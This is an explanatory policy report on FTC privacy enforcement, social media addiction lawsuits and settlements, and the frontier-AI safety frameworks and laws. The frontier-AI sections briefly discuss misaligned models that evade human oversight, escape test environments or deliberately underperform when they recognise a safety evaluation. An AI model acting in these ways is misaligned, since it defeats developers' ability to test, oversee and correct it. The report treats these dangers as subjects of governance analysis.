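All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but they disagreed about its recommendations. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) praised the findings on children and teenagers. She objected that the staff were trying to regulate companies through guidance, and feared that platforms would suppress controversial opinions if the agency told them to remove harmful content. Her concern about guidance is fair, since a company already under an FTC order has good reason to treat advice as an instruction. But the report was not legally binding, and Congress did not pass the general privacy law that the staff wanted.

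### What has survived

Andrew Ferguson took over as FTC chairman in January 2025, and in March President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, indicates what the new Commission has kept.

| Area | Under Khan | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location data | Unfairness suit against Kochava; action against General Motors | Final order against General Motors; proposed settlement with Kochava |
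| Manipulative design | Suit over Amazon Prime sign-ups and cancellations | $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon |
| Harm to young people | Unfairness claims against Epic Games and NGL | Unfairness claim against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over child abuse material and non-consensual videos |
| AI tools | Order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews | Order set aside as lacking a legal basis |
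| General rule on commercial data | Public consultation begun in 2022 | Apparently abandoned, according to Angel |

The FTC therefore still uses its unfairness authority mainly in individual cases about injuries that both parties recognise. Solow-Niederman found the same pattern in the earlier complaints. The Amazon case is a partial exception, but its civil penalty came under a separate statute on online subscriptions. The general rule, which would have restricted companies that had broken no promise, has fared worse than the rest of Khan's programme.

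The FTC still uses its authority over deception to police broken privacy promises. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which had allegedly shared millions of users' photographs with another company in violation of its own privacy policy. The settlement prohibits OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles data, much as the GeoCities order did for that company 27 years earlier.

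In July 2026 the FTC also tried to stretch deception to cover AI developers who steer their systems' answers towards objectives that users do not expect. Under its proposed policy, those developers would probably be guilty of false advertising. Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. If the FTC persists, Solow-Niederman may turn out to have overestimated how firmly precedent limits what counts as deception. But the theory still depends on a difference between what users expect and what they get, so a developer might be able to comply by disclosing its objectives frankly enough.

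Khan said it was hard to tell how much of her work would last, but Swift thought the FTC under Ferguson would probably stay concerned about children and addictive design. To some extent it has. In June 2025 the FTC held a workshop, planned under Khan, on how technology companies compete for children's attention. The new leadership dropped the earlier emphasis on market power and gave more attention to parental authority and age verification. In September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of AI chatbots on children and teenagers.

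Workshops and studies are not binding. The April 2026 testimony mentions no case against a social network for keeping teenagers on a feed it had described truthfully, and no rule like the one the 21 groups requested. Juries and state attorneys general went further in 2026, with verdicts against platforms and an August settlement with Meta. Together with a separate Texas agreement, that settlement could cost the company about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

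## Social media: harms to young users reach the courts

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, particularly girls' body image. The FTC's privacy work was poorly suited to this problem, because an app can do such harm without breaking a promise or misusing anyone's data. Within five years, private plaintiffs, several legislatures and nearly every state attorney general had taken up the issue, though they first had to find a way around section 230.

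### Suing over the design

Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after an app shows her hundreds of posts about extreme dieting. If she sues the company for showing them, section 230 will usually end the case, because other people wrote the posts. But she may also complain that the feed never ended, that each video started by itself, and that notifications woke her at night. The company wrote the software that did these things, and it would work the same way whatever the videos were about. Her lawyers can argue that the company could have protected her by changing that software, without reading or removing any posts.

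A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). A Snapchat filter displayed how fast a user was moving, and three young men died in a high-speed car crash soon after one of them opened the app. Two of the families said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court let them sue because their claim concerned Snap's role as a product designer, and Snap's duty to design a safe product did not depend on what anyone posted.

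A feed is a harder case because it can't harm anyone without the content in it. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects, and so removed most of section 230's protection without a repeal. This objection plausibly applies to recommendation algorithms, which choose between posts, but it is much weaker against autoplay or night-time notifications, which a company can switch off without favouring one post over another.

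Trial judges disagreed about which claims could proceed. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of hundreds of these lawsuits, ruled on the features one by one. She let claims over poor parental controls continue, but held that section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and the lack of night-time blocks. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversaw the parallel cases in California's state courts, rejected product liability but allowed the plaintiffs to sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The first jury to hear the "design-defect" theory therefore considered it as a negligence claim.

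### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, which left Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. YouTube argued, among other things, that it was not a social media platform.

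On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies were negligent and that this was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share was 70 per cent and Google's 30, as Nekkanti reports in *Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment*, an article for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which comes to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google. Judge Kuhl refused in June to order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. An appeals court could still decide that section 230 protects the features.

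Losing $6 million would make little difference to either company. But this was a test case, and the same award in each of 3,000 lawsuits would total $18 billion. Many other plaintiffs would probably lose, but the companies still had good reason to avoid more trials. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta in July, days before trial, after the other three defendants had settled. Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles test trial, as Law360 reported in *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November.

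### Deception and nuisance in New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta on a ground much closer to the one the FTC usually relies on. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 after an undercover operation in which a fake account for a 13-year-old girl was sent sexual images and solicitations. His case rested partly on the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids misleading consumers.

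To set the penalty, the jury estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. It imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The 75,000 figure counts uninformed users and does not measure how many children Instagram made ill.

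Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second claim without a jury. Torrez argued that Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. The judge agreed, comparing the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address the harm, and to introduce warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. These measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal.

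The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, although they had been the main targets of lawsuits like this one. An expert witness, Arvind Narayanan, had testified that Meta could train its algorithms to pursue goals such as education or well-being. But according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the judge reasoned that Meta's competitors use the same features and that restricting Meta alone would harm the company. Leaving a harm to the courts has this disadvantage because a judge can bind only the companies in the case, while a regulator can write one rule for all competitors.

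COPPA, a federal privacy law, also prevented the judge from ordering Meta to ask children under 13 for personal data, even to check their age. The public radio station KANW (2026) reported that Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still restricted what his office could do for children.

### The settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed features that drove compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected young children's data in violation of COPPA. In June 2026 Judge Rogers declined to decide their claims before trial, finding that the facts about deception and harmful design were in dispute. The trial began on 18 August. Eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's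 *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

The terms go much further than the FTC's orders against the company. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must stop notifications at night and during school, hide like counts from minors, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer minors a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check compliance.

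The settlement also partly solves the problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am. Meta will pay more than $12 billion, rising to about $17 billion over ten years if other companies settle, according to CalMatters. Even at the full amount, the average annual payment is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, 2026).

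Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still sue it, but they can't enforce the settlement, as JURIST explained in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B settlements* (2026). The published terms do not ban infinite scroll or autoplay, and a personalised feed remains available. Instagram will now block a 15-year-old at midnight unless a parent intervenes, but the settlement does not cover TikTok.

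State legislatures had already tried to impose some of these measures. A 2024 California law requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive" feed or sends notifications at night or during school. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, because it thought the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. Meta (2025) then filed its own suit against California's attorney general. Nine months later the company agreed to hide like counts from minors across most of the country.

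Companies can agree to restrictions that a legislature might not be able to impose. An expert interviewed for WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* thought that some of the changes would have been hard to legislate. But this approach depends on companies fearing that they will lose in court. If appeals courts reject the design theory, other platforms will have much less reason to accept the same terms.

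Some settlements concerned different dangers to children. A gaming platform agreed to pay Alabama, West Virginia and Nevada a total of $35 million over claims that it had failed to protect children from predators, according to Loeb & Loeb's *What Do the New Social Media Verdicts and Settlements Mean for Children's Privacy?*. It also promised to block chat until it had verified a user's age. This measure addresses contact with strangers but would do little to stop a child from playing all night.

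### What the evidence supports

Teenagers who use social media heavily have worse mental health on average. In a 2023 survey of New Mexico high-school students, those who used it more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide. But poor mental health may lead teenagers to use social media more, and a bad home life could cause both the heavy use and the poor mental health.

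Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, tried to separate these possibilities by adjusting for other factors in the survey and reviewing the medical literature. He estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media, and that this group made up 21 per cent of those with any mental health concern. By these figures, nearly half of the age group had a concern (0.10 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.48), so the category must be broad. He could adjust only for factors that the survey asked about.

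Studies with better designs give some support for a causal effect. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the state, said that most studies that follow adolescents over time find that social media leads to depression, and that in experiments, people who cut down on it become less lonely and depressed. One weakness of the experiments is that participants know whether they have cut down and may guess what the researchers expect.

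The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin avoided that difficulty in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Mental health worsened slightly after Facebook arrived, which is good evidence that a social network can cause harm. But Facebook had neither infinite scroll nor autoplay then, and the economists thought students were suffering from comparing themselves with others. The study is therefore better evidence for hiding like counts than for banning autoplay.

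The average effects seem to be small. *The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. It listed other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health, including gun violence, poverty and isolation. Meta argued in its defence that teen mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

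The average effect can be small even when a minority is seriously harmed. In a 2022 presentation, Meta's staff reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used it so late that it was probably cutting into their sleep. Heavy use probably makes a minority of teenagers noticeably worse off, but how much it contributed to the national decline is uncertain. Researchers know even less about which features cause the harm.

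The Los Angeles verdict can't settle these scientific disputes. Jurors in a civil case decide what is more likely than not, and under California law a substantial factor need not be the only or main cause. They heard evidence about one woman, and another jury could decide differently about someone else. Judge Biedscheid made the broader finding that Meta's platforms were a significant cause of a crisis among New Mexico's teenagers. He accepted that the crisis had other causes but did not think they excused Meta. Courts often have to assign responsibility before scientists agree on the size of an effect, and a regulator would have faced the same uncertainty.

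### The federal response

The FTC has taken an interest in children's use of social media but has no clear position on compulsive use. Speakers at its June 2025 workshop, *The Attention Economy*, discussed addictive design, but the agency did not follow it with a rule. That September it sued the maker of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, for collecting children's data without parental consent, sending users fake messages and misleading them about subscriptions. These were familiar claims under COPPA, the law on deception and the statute on online subscriptions.

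In February 2026 the FTC said it would let companies collect children's data without parental consent to verify users' ages. Gioino (2026), in *Trump's FTC backs off social media regulation*, criticised this as all but giving companies carte blanche. This overstates the change, because the exception covers only data used to verify age. But Gioino was right that protecting children's data conflicts with finding out who is a child. The FTC slightly relaxed its older protection for children's data to enforce age limits better.

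A month later Commissioner Mark Meador said that the agency was not examining every platform's design, but that an analysis of harm would inevitably include it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Will Weigh Product Design In Kids Safety, Commissioner Says* (2026). Loeb & Loeb also reported that the FTC intended to use section 5 against the design of online services. This could become a real change, but so far the FTC has mostly fitted the new harm into its old framing, by asking whether a company knew a child's age, got a parent's permission and told the truth. Those requirements don't oblige a company to make its feed easier to stop using.

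The FTC's mandate only partly explains its caution. New Mexico won its $375 million under a statute much like section 5, and the FTC itself had treated a default setting as unfair in the Epic Games case. The available penalties may matter more, since New Mexico could collect $5,000 for each violation, while the FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5. Congress could authorize such penalties and could also explicitly direct the agency to deal with compulsive use.

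Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. Their version would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features, to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use and eating disorders. The FTC would enforce this duty. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Critics feared that platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid liability, for example by hiding posts that help gay teenagers. The senators reintroduced the bill in 2025, and it has stalled again.

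A House version from December 2025 dropped the duty of care and would require platforms to have policies on a shorter list of dangers, which includes sexual exploitation and drugs but not compulsive use. It would also override state laws that relate to its provisions. California's attorney general could act on addictive feeds because the FTC's inaction left the states free to do so. Under the House bill, a state that wanted to go further might first have to persuade a court that its law covered a different subject.

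## Frontier AI: how company plans and safety institutes came to centre on catastrophe

Several public bodies regulated AI before any of them made a rule about catastrophe. In the United States, the FTC was arguably the first AI regulator. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. For most users it was already on, and they could not turn it off. The FTC treated this as deception, much as it had treated GeoCities' broken promise, but it also made Everalbum delete the models it had built from the photos.

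Later that year, New York City passed a law on hiring software. An employer that uses the software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor calculate how often it selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

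The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, modelled on product-safety law. The proposal would require companies to assess systems for hiring, credit and other high-risk uses before selling them, to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It had no legal force until a much-amended version became law in 2024.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why these early rules resemble each other. Systems that score job applicants and systems that score borrowers both help someone make decisions about people, so both raise questions of fairness, transparency and accountability. Regulators can also ask for meaningful tests, because the developer can compare the system's predictions with known outcomes.

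General-purpose chatbots have no single task to test, but existing regulators still acted on them, and the first binding measures concerned privacy and censorship. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the service went offline there for about a month. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect that August, covered political content, discrimination and training data.

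### A separate category of model

In 2023, companies, researchers and officials began to treat the most capable general-purpose models as needing their own rules. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defined frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Because this definition is based on a type of harm, it excludes a hiring tool, however badly the tool discriminates.

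Wang and colleagues think a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its many uses have no common purpose. A rule about the model can therefore refer to little except technical properties, such as its size or the computation used to train it. These are easy to measure but are poor indicators of most harms. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would prefer to regulate uses and their effects.

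The objection to regulating models rather than their uses is persuasive for discrimination, which depends on who uses a model and for what. It is weaker for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because the developer can test for that ability before release, and a regulator that waited for the use would be too late. The choice of what to regulate is therefore connected to which harms are addressed, since dangerous capabilities are among the few sources of harm that officials can look for in a model before release.

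### The first lists

Anthropic released the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy graded models by *AI Safety Levels*, based on laboratory biosafety levels. For each level, the company described capabilities that would make a model more dangerous and the protections it would need before going further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

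OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and release the model only if its grades were medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI said the aim was to track the level of catastrophic risk through evaluations. Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of machine-learning research.

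Governments were drawing up their own documents during the same months.

| Document | Harms named | Harms absent |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; self-copying models; bias; loss of privacy; undisclosed AI-generated content | Job loss, copyright |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Mass destruction through misuse, such as bioweapons, or through a model acting on its own | Bias, privacy, job loss |
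| Executive Order 14110, October 2023: reporting duty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Bias, privacy and job loss, which other parts of the order covered |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control; more briefly, bias and privacy | Job loss, copyright |
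| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Bias, privacy, job loss |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", for each company to specify | Any list of harms that every company must cover |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the White House commitments, and eight more joined in September. The companies promised to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect unreleased models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and pictures. The commitments were voluntary, but they had a little legal weight because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception.

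President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, addressed a wide range of concerns about AI, giving agencies tasks on civil rights, workers, patients, students, privacy and competition. Its main binding requirement for private developers was much narrower. A company training a very powerful model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster running at full speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

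The narrowness probably had a legal cause. An executive order can't create new powers over private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control fit that purpose fairly naturally, while a biased hiring tool does not. The Commerce Department thus became the first US regulator of frontier models as such, but its mandate came from this older law, much as the FAA's mandate over drones came from a definition written for aeroplanes.

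Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, deliberately or not. The declaration created no duties. At the next summit, in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks like Anthropic's, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company could choose its own risks and thresholds. Ministers at Seoul issued a separate statement that gave examples of severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight.

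### Misuse and loss of control

These lists combine two different dangers. In *misuse*, a person uses a model to do harm, for example by asking it how to make a nerve agent. In *loss of control*, the model does something harmful that its developer and users did not want and perhaps cannot stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate plans for malicious users and for misaligned models, meaning models that do not reliably act as their developers intend.

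OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious ones, and giving the most dangerous abilities only to customers it trusts. These measures don't help much if the model itself is the source of the danger. In that case, OpenAI would have to argue that the model is too limited to do the harm by itself, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or that it has no access to the tools it would need.

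The dangers also begin at different times. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, through a release or a theft, but a misaligned model could do damage inside the company that is still training it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to judge its safeguards against misuse adequate before a model goes to outside users. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it requires the same judgement before high-risk uses within the company. A regulator that acted only when a product went on sale would miss much of the danger from misaligned models.

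Some abilities contribute to both dangers. A model that is good at hacking can help a criminal, and could also break out of the isolated environment where its developer tests it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. Tests for misuse may also depend on the model's cooperation. The CBRN weapons assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately performed badly.

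Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the remedies in a similar way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. In a case of misuse, the authorities can already pursue someone under criminal law. When nobody intended the harm, responsibility falls mostly on the developer.

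### The order goes, and the institutes change

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring developers to report quarterly. The first US regulator of frontier models had held that role for less than fifteen months, but its framing of harm remained in company frameworks and in state legislatures' work on the next laws.

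The institutes that tested models never had binding powers, and companies gave them access voluntarily. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States set up an institute of the same name within the Commerce Department. The British institute's original plans covered dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but also effects on society such as bias and manipulation.

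In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

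CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI rules, treats the renamings as signs that the idea of AI safety was losing favour. The word "safety" did lose favour, but after the political change both institutes kept weapons and cyberattacks on their lists and dropped bias. Addressing those remaining risks appealed to a government that disliked regulation as well as to the one that had written the order. Drone surveillance similarly became a federal concern once officials could describe it as a matter of national security.

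The US government became more involved with frontier models again in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered requiring some form of review before release, but Trump's June order only invited companies to give the government early access. CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export control is another old security power, so the binding federal action of 2026, like that of 2023, came from a mandate concerned with foreign threats.

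### How companies revised their own lists

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the result as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The framework now tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself with the right equipment.

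OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list, explaining that it did not meet the company's criteria and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. It said it would deal with the problem by investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Google now groups it with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as a form of misuse, and covers AI research and misalignment in a separate part of the framework.

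Anthropic has changed its list of dangers less than the promise attached to it. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, for helping them make new ones, for misaligned systems in a position to commit sabotage, and for automating research that could upset the balance of power. Since February 2026, however, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues, plausibly, that if a careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace. But the change removed the simple commitment of 2023 to pause if the protections were not ready.

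Companies can still address other harms. Anthropic does so separately, through its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, the rules that customers must follow. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) responded to state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used its Claude models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The update, which also drew on cases of surveillance, gathered the company's scattered rules on such campaigns into one section.

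A company's response to a harm depends a good deal on which document covers it. Usage policies restrict customers and are enforced by the company mostly after release, while capability thresholds restrict the company itself and can delay a model. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Partly because of this evidence and partly because of a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September in *Path to Astra*. Evidence that Astra was unusually good at swaying voters would not have triggered any threshold in OpenAI's framework.

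### Why catastrophe?

OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons for its choice. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
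5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Suppose that a government uses a model to send every undecided voter in another country a stream of personal messages, and its preferred candidate wins narrowly. The causal path is plausible. Experimenters can measure how far a model's arguments change people's minds, although it would be hard to prove that the messages decided the election. Tailoring messages to millions of individual voters at almost no cost may well count as new, even though propaganda is old. The losing side can't easily have the election run again. Persuasion is excluded largely because OpenAI measures severity in deaths and property damage, and a stolen election need not kill anyone or destroy a known amount of property.

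An organisation can also set aside a severe risk because it is hard to measure. OpenAI judged that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it moved both out of its tracked categories, largely because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. It continued to train its models to refuse requests in both areas. According to Farber, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set aside terrorist attacks for a similar reason. OpenAI also moved some forms of autonomy to a list for further research because it did not consider its account of the danger mature enough.

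Advocates of the focus on catastrophe can also argue that nobody else was responsible for preventing one. In April 2023 the FTC and three other federal agencies said that their existing powers over discrimination and unfair practices applied to automated systems. No agency had a comparable power to stop a company from releasing a model that could help design a pathogen. Criminal law could punish the person who made the weapon, but only afterwards. In this sense AI's first regulators had left out catastrophe, and Executive Order 14110 took it up less than three years after the Everalbum settlement. The argument is limited, though, because an agency may have authority over a harm and still do little about it, as the FTC did for years with compulsive design. Critics also argue that attention to future disasters distracts from harms that people already suffer.

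### The companies' part in writing the list

A less flattering explanation is that the regulated firms chose which harms to address. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Biden signed his order. OpenAI (2023) described its approach to frontier risk to the Bletchley summit while it was still writing its framework. The Seoul commitments were meant to extend to the rest of the industry what a few companies were already doing, and CSIS thinks they were undemanding probably because they had been negotiated with the firms beforehand. GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

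The list also required little of the companies when they wrote it. As late as April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In 2023, a promise about future models restricted little, whereas a rule on copyright or biased output would have affected products already on sale. Callander's account of lobbying predicts this sort of choice. It may be relevant that Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause after models had begun to reach the thresholds.

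But self-interest does not explain the whole list. Governments had tried to control biological weapons for decades before the companies took up the issue, and the officials who drafted Biden's order had their own reasons to ask about them. METR, a non-profit that tests models, proposed responsible scaling policies before any company adopted one. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before there was a product to protect. Acting on the list has also become expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it monitors, and says that securing its research systems has been very costly.

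The companies' influence is easier to see in how the frameworks operate. A developer sets the threshold, tests its own model, judges whether its safeguards are sufficient and can rewrite the document afterwards. This control would be a problem even if everyone agreed on which harms to address. A company can also drop a harm from its framework without anyone else's approval, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

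OpenAI has since had to put manipulation back in its plans, at least on paper, because the European code of practice requires companies to consider it. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including interference in elections. It uses a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it has three tiers of risk for each of the other dangers and none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area that it would mostly rather monitor after release.

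## Frontier AI laws: which harms the definitions cover

OpenAI's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage matches the definition of catastrophic risk in a California law, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since copied that definition almost word for word. The definition determines what the largest developers must assess, publish and report in all three states. It is narrower in some ways than the definition in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

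### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol and an annual independent audit.

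The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model. It also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also selects models by the computation used to train them, without considering whether they make critical decisions.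 It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of developers.

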